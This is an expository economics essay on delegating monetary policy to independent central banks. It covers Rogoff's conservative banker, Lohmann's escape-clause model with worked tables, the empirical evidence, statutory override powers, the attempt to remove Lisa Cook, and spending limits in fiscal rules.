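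Brash's salary did not depend on inflation. In a 1999 interview quoted by Chortareas and Miller, he said the legislation omitted such a link because of the likely public reaction to "a great six-figure bonus for delivering low inflation" while unemployment was peaking.

It is unclear how much the contract itself achieved. Walsh reported research finding that the public's inflation expectations fell only after inflation did, which suggests that the bank had to earn its credibility rather than get it from the law. One test found the target credible only from mid-1992, after inflation had been inside the band for more than six months. But Hutchison found that the gap between the public's expectations and the bank's own forecasts narrowed after the act. Inflation had fallen faster than either the public or the bank expected. Walsh also thought the reforms partly reflected a commitment to low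 inflation that New Zealand already had.

The first real test came in 1995, when the bank forecast that consumer price inflation would exceed 3 per cent. It argued that "underlying" inflation, its own measure, would peak at 1.9 per cent and so stay inside the band. Walsh took this as a sign that a central bank could get around the act's careful accountability. Inflation did overshoot, but Brash kept his job and was still governor in 1999. At the end of 1996 he and a new government agreed on a wider band of 0 to 3 per cent.

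This does not prove that the threat of dismissal was empty. The agreement allowed exceptions, and firing a governor over a brief overshoot would probably have done the government more harm than good. But the public could not easily tell a justified exception from a favour, and Walsh's model requires the threat to be convincing in such cases.

### Who enforces the contract?

In the earlier example, the charge of 2 is in force and wages are already set in the expectation of zero inflation. If the government enforces the charge and there is no shock, society's loss is 2. If it waives the charge, the banker chooses 1 per cent inflation, output rises by a point and the loss falls to 1. Waiving the charge also reduces the loss by 1 in a year with an oil shock. With Rogoff's banker, the legislature could gain only about 0.5 by stepping in, because that banker removes less of the bias than the contract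 does.

McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argued that a government that cannot commit itself to low inflation cannot commit itself to a contract that delivers low inflation either. Such contracts, he wrote, "merely relocate" the motive for inconsistency. He also denied that the inflation bias was inevitable, arguing that nothing forces a central bank to act with discretion and that it can respond to shocks and keep average inflation low without any special device. He repeated both points in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1996).

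Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, built the objection into a model in which the government can replace its delegate. If the government loses nothing by doing so, delegation does not improve credibility. If it loses something, delegation makes bad outcomes less bad but makes the best policy harder to sustain. Barro and Gordon's reputation model suggests that the best policy is harder to sustain because the government has less to fear from breaking its word when a central banker who is hard to remove will limit the inflation that follows.

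Thomas Palley makes a political version of the argument in *Central Bank Independence* (2019), which claims that the case for independence fails by its own economic logic. He argues that self-interested politicians would have no reason to appoint a strict banker or punish her for missing a target, and that if politicians do these things, they were not self-interested and independence was unnecessary. This is a weak reply to Kydland and Prescott, because the government in their model is benevolent and still benefits from binding itself. It is a stronger reply to the popular view that independence protects the public from politicians chasing votes.

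The usual reply to McCallum is that moving the problem can help, depending on where it moves. Walsh argued that changing an institution costs a government more than changing a policy, especially if the change needs a supermajority or must be announced publicly. In the example, any cost above 1 would protect the contract. In *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) attributed such costs to political institutions, which can slow renegotiation, reduce what a government gains from it or block it entirely. They cited the European Central Bank as a credible case. New Zealand's protection was weaker, since two signatures were enough to widen the target.

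Delaying a policy change can help even if nobody can prevent it. *Institutions for Monetary Stability* proposed that politicians choose a board of trustees with long terms, who would choose the policymakers. A government that wanted looser money would have to wait until it had replaced enough trustees, and by then people would have signed new wage contracts with the change in mind.

Another reply concerns impatient governments. In Barro and Gordon's model, a government with a high discount rate cannot sustain low inflation through reputation alone. *Delegation of Monetary Policy* shows that such a government can sustain zero inflation, when it otherwise could not, by announcing one incentive scheme for the central bank and suitably choosing the scheme it actually applies. Delegation here makes up for the principal's impatience through the delegate's incentives rather than the delegate's patience.

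McCallum himself supports independent central banks, for a reason that has little to do with contracts. In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (2010), he pointed out that looser policy raises output within two or three months, while inflation follows after a year or two. Suppose looser policy brings a gain worth 10 now and a loss worth 12 in two years. An official who discounts at 5 per cent a year values the loss at about 10.9 today and keeps policy unchanged, while one who discounts at 20 per cent values it at 8.3 and loosens. In this case a more patient delegate produces less inflation, even if nobody remembers past promises.

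For these reasons he opposed proposals in Congress that year to make the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks political appointees or take away their votes on interest rates. He wanted Congress to choose a price index and leave the Federal Reserve to hold it steady. His earlier objection still applies to this plan, because a legislature impatient for the extra output has the same reason to take control of those appointments.

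## What the record of independent central banks shows

If the models are right, countries with independent central banks should have lower inflation than others and, on average, no less output. Economists began testing this in earnest around 1990. They first had to measure independence, and most did so by scoring how much of it the law gave each central bank.

Davide Romelli's index of central bank independence, one of the most complete, rates a bank's legal framework on 42 criteria, each scored from 0 to 1 (González-Páramo 2024, *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts*). For example, a bank scores 1 on appointments if its own council appoints the governor and 0 if the finance minister does. A governor's term of eight years or more scores 1, and a term of under four years scores 0. A bank also scores higher if price stability is its only goal and if it may not lend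 to the government.

### A free lunch?

In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 OECD countries using an earlier index of this kind. Countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, and their growth was neither weaker nor more volatile. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, recounts the result in his speech *Central bank independence – why it matters* (Nagel, 2026). Debelle and Fischer found much the same and wrote that independence looked like a "free lunch".

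In Rogoff's model, a conservative central banker keeps inflation steady by letting output absorb more of each shock. If countries face similar shocks and differ only in how strict their central bankers are, those with steadier inflation should have less steady output. Debelle and Fischer found the opposite for 1960 to 1992. Countries with volatile inflation also had volatile growth, although the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they excluded Greece. They suspected that countries with independent central banks also had abler central bank staff and more disciplined governments, which caused fewer shocks of their own. If so, some of the benefits attributed to delegation have other causes.

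Debelle and Fischer found that output losses in recessions were larger, on average, in countries with more independent central banks. In the early 1980s, Germany lost output worth 21.2 per cent of GDP while lowering inflation by about 6 percentage points, or 3.6 per cent for each point. The United States lost 1.8 per cent for each point. In earlier recessions, however, the United States lost more per point in 1969–71 than Germany did in 1965–67. The Bundesbank had as good a reputation as any central bank, so people who trusted it should have lowered their inflation expectations quickly and spared Germany a deep recession. Debelle and Fischer's explanation was that in a country with a credible central bank, inflation responds less to a given fall in output. Independence may therefore lower inflation without reducing average output over decades, but lead to larger output losses in the years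 when a central bank has to bring inflation back down.

### The law and the practice

Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti added emerging and developing countries in 1992. Greater legal independence, as measured by their index, went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in the others. They then tried a cruder measure, how often a country changed its central bank governor, and found that among the others, those that replaced governors often had higher inflation.

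This fits the reputation model, in which a governor who may lose her job next year cannot credibly promise much. It also shows that a fixed term in law can fail to protect a governor. Turkish law gave the central bank governor a five-year term until 2019, yet the bank had at least six governors between 2016 and mid-2023. President Erdoğan fired one in 2020 and another in March 2021 after they raised interest rates. Inflation passed 80 per cent in 2022.

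Turnover has problems as a measure too. High inflation can lead to a governor's dismissal, so the causation may run backwards, as Nagel acknowledges. A governor who always does what the president wants may also keep the job for years and so count as independent.

A central bank's independence can change in practice while the law hardly changes. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 and redesigned it in 1935, but Kovner points out in *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money* (2026) that its independence in practice developed over the following decades, notably through a 1951 agreement with the Treasury.

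More recently, Vasso Ioannidou and three co-authors found that many countries have strengthened their central banks' legal independence since 1980 while appointing governors on more political grounds. Such appointments weaken the link between legal independence and low inflation, and are associated with worse inflation outcomes. This is what one would expect from Rogoff's argument, which relies on choosing the right person. Even if a government cannot give the governor orders, it can appoint someone who already shares its preferences.

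### Posen's objection

Adam Posen, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued in 1995 that politicians grant central banks independence where influential groups, above all in finance, oppose inflation. Those groups would push for low inflation whatever the law said, so their opposition may explain both the independence and the low inflation.

The indices make this problem worse. They score a central bank higher if its mandate puts price stability first, so they partly measure how much legislators wanted low inflation when they wrote the law. The early samples also contained few clear cases of independence. By González-Páramo's count, only the central banks of Germany, Switzerland, Austria, Denmark and the United States had much independence before 1980. Anything else those countries had in common could produce the same correlation. For Germany, Debelle and Fischer cite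 the political scientist Peter Hall, who gave industry-wide wage bargaining at least as much credit for low inflation as the Bundesbank.

To separate cause from correlation, researchers can look for something that affects inflation only through its effect on central bank independence. Christopher Crowe and Ellen Meade used this method, known as instrumental variables, in 2008 and still found that greater independence went with lower inflation. Suitable instruments are hard to find, since most things that shape a country's central bank law probably also affect inflation in other ways.

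In 2021 Itai Agur found that in advanced economies, reforms that made central banks more independent came before falls in inflation, and that falls in inflation did not predict reforms. This rules out the idea that countries make their central banks independent once inflation is low. Posen could still be partly right, because a public that has lost patience with inflation might demand a new law first and accept painful interest rates afterwards.

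Jakob de Haan and Jeroen Klomp published two papers in 2010 on whether central bank independence affects inflation, and their results seem to conflict. In one, they pooled 59 earlier studies and found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with the expected result were more likely to be published. They still found a real effect after correcting for it. In the other, they let the effect vary across more than 100 countries and found it significant only in a minority.

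Later studies disagree about which countries benefit. In 2019, Kokoszczyński and Mackiewicz-Łyziak found an effect only in developing economies, while in 2021 Lim found one only in advanced economies. González-Páramo, drawing on other recent work, reports that independence lowers inflation in both groups and even in autocracies, though by less in the low-inflation years of the late 2010s. Nagel concludes that the effect often shrinks when researchers deal with the causation problem but remains statistically and economically significant. Nagel runs an independent central bank and González-Páramo used to help run one, so neither is neutral, but the studies they cite do mostly find that independence lowers inflation.

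One explanation for the uneven results is that the effect of independence depends on how constrained politicians already are. In 2008 Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors argued that independence should do little where constraints are strong, because policy is reasonable there anyway, or where they are almost absent, because politicians can get around the law. The four found that inflation fell most in countries between these extremes.

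So a shared dislike of inflation probably explains a good part of the original correlation. Delegation can still help, because in Kydland and Prescott's argument the government fails to reach its goal even though everyone agrees on it. A public that dislikes inflation may need an independent central bank to keep inflation low, and the bank may need that public to defend it. Otmar Issing, later the European Central Bank's first chief economist, said in 1993 that independence was necessary but not sufficient for price stability, though "necessary" seems too strong if the effect shows up in only a minority of countries.

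The cross-country evidence is even less useful for judging which kind of delegation works. A typical index combines long terms, narrow mandates and bans on lending to the government, and none of the indices measures how patient the banker is. González-Páramo notes that these features tend to occur together, so it hardly matters how an index weights them. Because the features occur together, it is also hard to tell whether low inflation comes from the banker's preferences, her incentives or her job security.

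### Comparing a country with itself

Posen's objection has less force when comparing periods within one country, since a nation's dislike of inflation rarely changes much from one quarter to the next. Political pressure on the central bank does change that quickly, so economists have tried to measure it.

In 1995 Thomas Havrilesky measured political pressure on the Federal Reserve by hand. He read *Wall Street Journal* issues from 1964 to 1991 and scored each signal from the executive branch to the Federal Reserve as +1 or −1, depending on whether it called for easier or tighter money. A one-unit change in his index went with a change of about 0.05 percentage points in the Federal Reserve's interest rate. In 2021 Carola Binder used news archives to build a monthly record of political pressure on 118 central banks, and found that inflation tended to be higher after politicians had pressed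 for easier money.

A government may also press hardest when the economy is weak and a rate cut is coming anyway, which makes the effect of the pressure hard to isolate. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) tried to get around this problem by using the daily schedules of presidents from Roosevelt to Obama, which list more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Nixon had 160 of them and Clinton 6. Many involved no pressure, since a president may simply want advice in a recession.

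Drechsel therefore looked for surprises in the quarterly data in which contacts rose, interest rates fell and prices rose. He also required such a surprise to be the main reason for the burst of contacts in late 1971, when Nixon was pressing Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, to ease policy before the 1972 election. Ten extra contacts in a quarter lowered interest rates by about one percentage point at first and left prices about 4 per cent higher several years later. Nixon and Burns had 17 contacts in each of the last two quarters of 1971, so half that rate for six months is 17 contacts. Multiplying the effect of ten contacts by 1.7 gives Drechsel's headline figure, a price level about 7 per cent higher after a decade, or roughly 0.7 points of extra inflation a year.

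Output and employment showed little sign of any gain, as the theory predicts, and the evidence on expectations also fits the theory. Pressure raised inflation expectations much more than an ordinary rate cut did, and Drechsel estimated a larger rise in prices when he tied the episodes to newspaper coverage. People apparently reacted to what they learned about the pressure as well as to the lower rates.

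The method partly assumes its result, because Drechsel counted a surprise as pressure only if prices rose at first. He then estimated how large and lasting the rise was. Simpler methods also gave a strong rise in prices. The United States abandoned the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates in 1971, which could have raised prices by itself. But when Drechsel looked for a generic inflationary shock in 1971, without using the contacts, the effect on prices was short-lived. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Federal Reserve in the 1960s gave similar results to using Nixon alone. Still, most of the pressure he detects occurred in the 1970s, and his estimates outside the 1960s and 1970s are very uncertain.

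Sahm (2026), in *The Fed's credibility depends on resisting politics, not playing it*, provides a crude check on whether the Federal Reserve has followed the electoral calendar in recent decades. From 1984 to 2024, the Fed changed its interest rate target in 45 per cent of all two-month periods and in 43 per cent of those just before a federal election. These figures cover only how often the rate changed, so they would miss a habit of cutting before elections and raising afterwards. Sahm was answering Rogoff, who suggested in August 2026 that the Fed delay its next rate decision until after the midterm elections, if it could, to avoid provoking President Trump. This is a strange suggestion from the economist who proposed the conservative banker. A central bank that times its decisions to avoid a fight has given up some of its independence, even if its legal protections are intact.

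A lack of presidential criticism is also hard to interpret, because a president has less reason to complain about a central bank that he expects to agree with him. A Commerzbank index, reported in FXStreet's *Federal Reserve* (2026), showed Trump's criticism of the Fed dying down after Kevin Warsh replaced Jerome Powell as chair in May 2026. But Naidu and Kahn (2026), in *The Fed, Trump and Warsh*, thought Warsh was more inclined than Powell to lower rates.

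### How investors reacted to pressure on the Federal Reserve

The pressure on Powell was unusually direct. In January 2026 he revealed a Justice Department subpoena, officially about building renovations, and called it part of a campaign for lower rates. The administration also tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, but the Supreme Court blocked the attempt. Investors' reactions to such pressure appear in financial prices within minutes or days, long before any effect on inflation.

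Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2019), in *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, measured how market prices changed in a short window around each of Trump's first-term tweets criticising the Federal Reserve. Investors lowered their forecasts of the Fed's interest rate. Long-term Treasury yields fell and shares rose, as they usually do when investors expect easier money.

Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026), in *Jawboning the Fed*, sorted Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025 and found 666 occasions on which a serving politician publicly pressed the Federal Reserve, 579 of them for easier money. Each call for easier money lowered the interest rate that investors expected for the current month by about 0.009 percentage points, equivalent to raising the chance of a quarter-point cut by roughly 4 percentage points. The effect faded for rates expected more than three months ahead. It was larger outside Trump's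 two terms, perhaps because investors learned to ignore the near-daily complaints during those terms.

If investors had believed the Federal Reserve was completely independent, these statements should have had no effect. The effect could also arise because politicians call for cuts when the economy needs them, so Baretti and colleagues tested whether it depended on the party of the president who appointed each governor. It was much larger when governors appointed by presidents of the sitting president's party held a majority on the Board of Governors. The need for lower rates in a weak economy doesn't depend on who sits on the board, so this suggests that investors expected some governors to be more accommodating. It also supports Ioannidou's point about appointments.

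Expected inflation did not rise after these events, and volatility in share and bond markets did not change. Investors seem to have expected slightly lower rates for a few months without doubting that the Federal Reserve would control inflation in the end.

Reactions since 2025 look different. In his speech, Nagel presented unpublished results from Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, two Bundesbank economists who studied Trump's social media posts and selected press reports about the Federal Reserve after his return to office. As in the first term, Treasury yields fell and the dollar weakened. But shares also fell, volatility increased and the price of gold surged. Frankovic and Karau conclude that investors were moving from American shares into Treasuries and also out of American assets altogether. Market measures of expected inflation, if anything, fell slightly. Nagel interprets this as fears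 about American institutions and growth outweighing fears of inflation.

This evidence warrants some caution. For the second term, Baretti and colleagues count 70 trading days of pressure in their own measure but only 31 in Frankovic and Karau's. Any flight from American assets also seems to have been limited, since the ECB (2026) found that demand for them stayed strong through most of 2025 and early 2026.

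Stable inflation expectations do not prove that the pressure was harmless. Drechsel found that expectations rose only after a fairly long delay, so a study of price changes around a post would miss the rise. Investors may also have trusted the law, or the 12-member committee that sets rates, on which the chair has only one vote. Or they may have trusted the voters, who had lived through 9 per cent inflation in 2022 and might punish any government that brought it back. Market prices cannot show whom or what investors trusted, but if it was the voters, expectations stayed low because the public dislikes inflation, as Posen would have predicted, and delegation deserves less of the credit.

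## Overriding an independent delegate at a cost

Most central banks owe their independence to a law, and whoever passed the law can repeal it. The force of McCallum's objection that delegation only relocates the problem therefore depends on how hard it would be for a government to take the decision back. Rogoff's banker is safe only if it is very hard. But in a war or a deep slump, a government may have good reason to overrule her. *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann 2003) returns to Lohmann's 1992 model, in which the government appoints a conservative banker but can overrule or dismiss the banker at a cost. Economists call such a power an escape clause.

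### How the threat works without being used

The government first chooses the banker and the cost of overruling her, $c$. People form expectations and sign wage contracts, and then the shock arrives. The banker sets inflation. Finally, the government either accepts her choice or overrules her at cost $c$ and sets inflation itself.

It is easiest to start from the last step. With $a = 1$ and $w = 1$, as in the running example, a government that takes over chooses what it would choose under discretion:

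$$p_G = \frac{p_e + k - e}{2}$$

If the banker has chosen some other rate $p$, taking over reduces the government's loss by $(p - p_G)^2$. It therefore overrules her only if

$$(p - p_G)^2 > c$$

The government does not overrule the banker as long as her rate is within $\sqrt{c}$ of its own preferred rate. If her preferred rate is inside that band, she chooses it. Otherwise, she chooses the edge closest to it, because being overruled would give her a rate she likes even less.

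Take the banker who puts a weight of 0.3 on output, and let $k$ be 2 and the cost of overruling her be 1. Suppose there is no shock in three years out of four, a shock that cuts output by 4 per cent in one year in eight, and a shock that raises it by 4 per cent in one year in eight. The shock variance is still 4, so the earlier losses still apply. People expect the average inflation rate, which is 0.73 per cent.

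| Shock to output | Banker's preferred inflation (%) | Government's preferred inflation (%) | Government's gain from taking over | Inflation she sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 1.37 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| −4 per cent | 1.55 | 3.37 | 3.29 | 2.37 |
| +4 per cent | −0.29 | −0.63 | 0.12 | −0.29 |

In a quiet year the government would like more inflation, but it would gain less than 1, the cost of overriding the banker. After the bad shock it would override her if she set the rate she prefers, so she raises inflation to 2.37 per cent, where overriding her would gain the government exactly 1. The government therefore leaves her in charge and never incurs the cost. Output falls by about 2.4 per cent after the shock, compared with 3.1 per cent if nobody could overrule her.

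Debelle and Fischer noted that such a banker responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones. In the example, each extra point of lost output raises inflation by about 0.23 points while she follows her own judgement, and by half a point once she is at the edge of the band.

### From zero cost to infinite cost

The same banker behaves very differently as the cost changes:

| Cost of overruling her | Average inflation (%) | Inflation after the bad shock (%) | Society's expected loss |
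|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.18 | 3.09 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.37 | 3.41 |
| Above about 3.2 | 0.60 | 1.52 | 3.47 |

If overriding the central banker costs the government nothing, appointing her has no effect. Above a cost of about 3.2, the threat of an override never affects her, and she behaves like Rogoff's banker. Lohmann wrote that Rogoff in effect assumes an infinite cost and Posen a cost of zero, and that real institutions fall in between.

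The escape clause reduces the loss by only 0.06 here, but it also lets the government appoint a stricter banker. A banker with a weight of 0.2 gives a loss of 3.52 if she cannot be overruled and 3.37 if the government can overrule her at a cost of 1. Since the government can overrule her in the worst shocks, it can choose her with ordinary years in mind.

The override clause works less well with a rigid rule in place of a banker. Suppose a law fixes inflation at zero, there are no shocks, and suspending the law costs the government 2. If people expect zero inflation, suspending the law would gain the government only 1, so it keeps the law. If they expect 2 per cent, keeping the law would cause a recession and suspending it would gain 4, so the government suspends it and inflation is 2 per cent. Either expectation is therefore self-fulfilling. Fixed exchange rates that a government can abandon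 at a cost have the same known weakness. A banker who cares only about inflation avoids the problem in this example, because she could allow a little inflation to keep the government from overriding her, and people who know that have no reason to expect 2 per cent.

A more serious weakness is that the government can use the threat just as effectively for bad reasons. Suppose there is no shock but an election is near, and the government suddenly wants output 6 per cent above normal instead of 2. Its preferred inflation rate rises to 3.37 per cent, exactly as after the bad shock, so the banker sets inflation at 2.37 per cent. If people see the election coming, they expect more inflation, and the only rate consistent with their expectations is 4 per cent, with no extra output. Without a banker, that rate would be 6 per cent.

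In later models, political pressure varies over time, and the best policy a central bank can sustain depends on how independent it is and how unstable politics is. Under heavy pressure, the central bank may do better to give in partly, since a government that took over monetary policy would inflate more.

The option to override makes independence hard to observe. If a government has never overruled its central bank, the bank may have been free to do as it liked, or it may have given way each time they disagreed.

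### Who makes the government pay

In Lohmann's 1992 model the cost is just a number. She later attributed it to an audience, meaning people who notice that the government has broken an arrangement and can punish it. Voters can turn against the government, unions can demand higher wages and investors can move their money abroad. A minister can claim that the press misquoted a promise about inflation, but sacking a governor who refused to cut rates is much harder to explain away.

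Voters can remove a government, but few of them follow monetary policy closely enough to tell justified exceptions from abuses. Specialists can tell the difference, so they can forgive the justified ones, but they have few votes. The Bundesbank announced a money supply target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it, but it explained the misses to those who followed monetary policy, and its reputation did not suffer.

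The German central bank also had defenders who cared little about inflation, the regional states. They appointed most of its council and controlled the second chamber of parliament, which had to approve changes to the law governing the bank. They defended the bank mainly to protect their right to make appointments. In the reforms of 1957 and 1992, the federal government got roughly what it wanted, but only after delay and political bargaining. Lohmann thought this a good way for an institution to change, because the burden fell on politicians rather than the economy. She compared the arrangement to a machine part designed to break first, which protects the rest of the machine and is cheap to replace.

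### Override powers in law

Several countries have written an escape clause into their central bank laws.

| | What the government can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand (1989 act) | Order the bank to pursue an aim other than price stability | The order lasts at most 12 months unless renewed, and has to be public |
| Canada (since 1967) | Send the bank a written directive, after consulting the governor | The directive must be specific, cover a stated period and appear in print at once |
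| Australia (1959 act) | Set the policy itself if it cannot settle a disagreement with the bank | Parliament receives statements from both sides |
| United Kingdom (since 1998) | Give the Bank of England directions in extreme economic circumstances | The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case |
| Euro area | Nothing | The treaty forbids instructions, and every member state would have to ratify a change |

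None of the four governments with such a power is known to have used it. In Australia, an official review recommended abolishing the power in 2023, but Parliament kept it when reforming the central bank the following year.

New Zealand also shows why the size of an override's formal cost can be misleading. Instead of using the override, a government that wanted looser policy could renegotiate the inflation target, as one did at the end of 1996. The new target also had to be made public, but it looked like an ordinary agreement.

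Canada's override power grew out of a dispute between the government and James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada. Coyne had kept money tight while unemployment was high and had criticised the country's economic policies in public speeches. By law, the cabinet could neither direct him nor simply dismiss him. At the end of May 1961, seven months before his term ended, the finance minister, Donald Fleming, asked him to resign, and the government objected to an increase in his pension. Coyne refused to resign and took his case to the press.

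The government then introduced a bill declaring Coyne's post vacant. The House of Commons passed it without hearing him. The Senate, where the opposition had a majority, let him testify and rejected the bill in July, and he resigned straight afterwards. The government had got rid of him in about six weeks, but had suffered a public defeat. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government could direct the bank if the two disagreed, and that the governor would then be expected to resign. The 1967 law formalized the government's power to issue a directive.

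The affair became a dispute over the governor's conduct partly because the government had no open way to overrule his policy. A published directive forces a government to say what it wants the bank to do differently and to accept responsibility for the result.

In the euro area, courts also protect individual governors. In 2019 the European Union's Court of Justice annulled Latvia's decision to bar its central bank governor from office during a bribery investigation, because Latvia had not presented enough evidence against him.

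### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

An American president has no power to direct the Federal Reserve on interest rates. Congress can change the law, but the president can only appoint governors, with the Senate's consent, and remove them "for cause". The seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms and set interest rates together with representatives of the regional banks.

According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), William Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance regulator, published a letter on 20 August 2025 accusing Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve, she had claimed two homes at once as her principal residence. Less than half an hour later, President Trump posted that she must resign. On 25 August he declared her fired, the first such attempt in the central bank's 111-year history. Her term was due to run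 until 2038.

Cook denied wrongdoing and sued. Her lawyers said she might have made a mistake on a form, and one of them told the court that, for the president, "cause" meant refusing to go along with a rate cut, according to CBS News' *Judge grapples with Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook as Fed governor*. A district judge ordered that she stay in office during the case, and an appeals court left the order in place.

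On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided her case together with another that could have made it irrelevant, *Trump v. Slaughter*. In *Slaughter*, six of the nine justices held that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, for any reason. The president had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner, because her service did not fit his priorities. The majority reasoned that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president so that he can answer to voters. It overruled whatever remained of a 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners. Dozens of agencies have similar protections, and the ruling's long-term effect on them is hard to predict, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

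The *Slaughter* ruling did not cover the Federal Reserve, and in *Trump v. Cook* five justices ruled that its governors keep their protection from removal. They placed the Federal Reserve in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which presidents had not controlled. Only Justice Thomas argued that the protection was unconstitutional, and the government had conceded that it was constitutional. Justices Alito and Barrett objected, among other things, to deciding so much at an interim stage of the case.

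The Supreme Court majority rejected both sides' definitions of cause. The government wanted almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness to count. Cook wanted to limit cause to poor performance in office or ineligibility for the job, which would have excluded the mortgage allegations. The majority set a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The main question is whether the charge shows unfitness or is an excuse to find a "more congenial" replacement.

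The president lost on a narrower point, because he had not given Cook an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The justices did not decide whether she had committed fraud or whether the president had cause to remove her, and they said he was free to try again.

The White House wrote to Cook in August 2026 that Trump was considering dismissing her, and on 7 October he announced a "committee of inquiry" of three administration officials, including his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett. President Taft had set up a committee of the same name before firing two customs appraisers, a precedent the Supreme Court had mentioned in passing. According to *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, the committee must make findings and recommend whether there is cause to remove her. Its closed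 hearing, first planned for early November, was moved to 14 December.

On 17 November Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, released a letter refusing to take part in the hearing. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes, lawyer* describes his complaints. Hassett had already made comments about Cook that Lowell took as prejudging the case, and she would have to hand over her documents at once, while the White House could withhold its own until seven days before the hearing. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported that the administration had warned that the committee might draw conclusions against her if she stayed away. In mid-November she was still a governor, and both the hearing and the lawsuit were ahead.

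### Making an override cheaper

Delay, which Rogoff had also counted on, has been Cook's main protection. Almost 15 months after the president declared her fired, she was still in office. But the delay has depended on a single vote in the Supreme Court, and notice and a hearing would take little effort, since the justices said a brief written exchange could be enough. If the committee recommends dismissal, the main remaining difficulty would be persuading a court that the mortgage allegations meet the threshold.

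The allegations also reduce the political penalty for firing a governor. Lohmann's audiences can punish a president who fires her over interest rates, because everyone can see what he is doing. If he fires her over a mortgage form, voters have to judge his motives, and many will reasonably conclude that a central banker who lied to a lender should go. Even if she did lie, he may have fired her over interest rates.

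Removal would also affect the governors who stayed. The majority in *Trump v. Cook* worried that if any past misstep could be used as a pretext for removal, governors would have this in mind when voting. The banker in Lohmann's model likewise gives way to avoid being overruled, but only after large shocks, when the government would gain more than it lost by overruling her. If a pretext were easy to find, governors would give way in ordinary years too.

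Overriding a delegate brings no political penalty if voters approve. In 1832 President Jackson vetoed an extension of the Second Bank's charter, presenting the bank as a tool of the rich, and then easily won re-election. The bank lost its national role, and Congress created another central bank only about 80 years later, in response to a series of financial panics. A delegate whose independence depends on voters' support has little protection against a president who can persuade them that it serves someone else's interests.

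The easiest method is to wait for vacancies and fill them, which requires no override and which the law expressly allows. It is slow because the terms are staggered, and the new appointees may not do what the president hoped. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates under Kevin Warsh, the chair Trump had appointed, although Trump had long been calling for cuts. The appointment and the threats against Cook had therefore not given him control of the decision. They may still have affected it, because in Lohmann's model a banker under threat can keep resisting the government, but less than she would if nobody could remove her.

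## Sovereign wealth funds and budget rules

A government that plans to save its oil money and then spends it has a present bias, which delegating to a more patient agent addresses directly. Governments can have this bias even if no voter does. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) cites a proof that when citizens discount the future at different rates, any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimous wishes leads to time-inconsistent choices, unless one person decides for everyone. Changes of government have a similar effect. A party that values public spending mainly when it controls the money, and has an even chance of being in power in any later year, gives later spending about half the weight it gives spending today.

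A government could fix its spending in advance if future needs were predictable, but a fixed amount would be badly wrong in a war or recession.

### How tight a limit should be

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out how much freedom to leave. Their paper is mostly about people saving for retirement, but they also apply it to spending caps for governments. Suppose a government has 100 to divide between spending now, $c$, and saving for later, $k$. The need for spending now, $\theta$, varies. Before the government learns $\theta$, it wants to maximise the average of

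$$\theta\,U(c) + W(k)$$

where $U$ and $W$ measure the benefits of spending now and later. Once it knows $\theta$, it maximises

$$\theta\,U(c) + \beta\,W(k)$$

with $\beta$ below 1. Nobody outside the government can verify $\theta$, so a rule cannot refer to it.

For example, suppose both benefits are logarithmic, $\beta$ is 0.8, and $\theta$ is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5. The original plan is then to spend $100\,\theta/(\theta+1)$, but a government with full discretion spends $100\,\theta/(\theta+0.8)$.

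| Need ($\theta$) | Spending under the original plan | Spending if the government is free | Spending with a limit of 55.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| 1.0 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 1.25 | 55.6 | 61.0 | 55.6 |
| 1.5 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 55.6 |

No need in this example can justify spending more than 60, so a limit of 60 never blocks justified spending. The best limit is lower, at 55.6, which is the right amount for the average need among the cases where the limit binds. It allows too little spending in the worst emergencies and too much when need is moderate. Judged by the original plan, it removes about two fifths of the loss caused by a government with no limit. Always spending 50 would cause nearly twice as much loss as having no limit.

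The best limit is tighter when the bias is stronger. If $\beta$ were 0.5, the best limit would be 50. The government would reach it even when its need was smallest, so it would have no discretion left.

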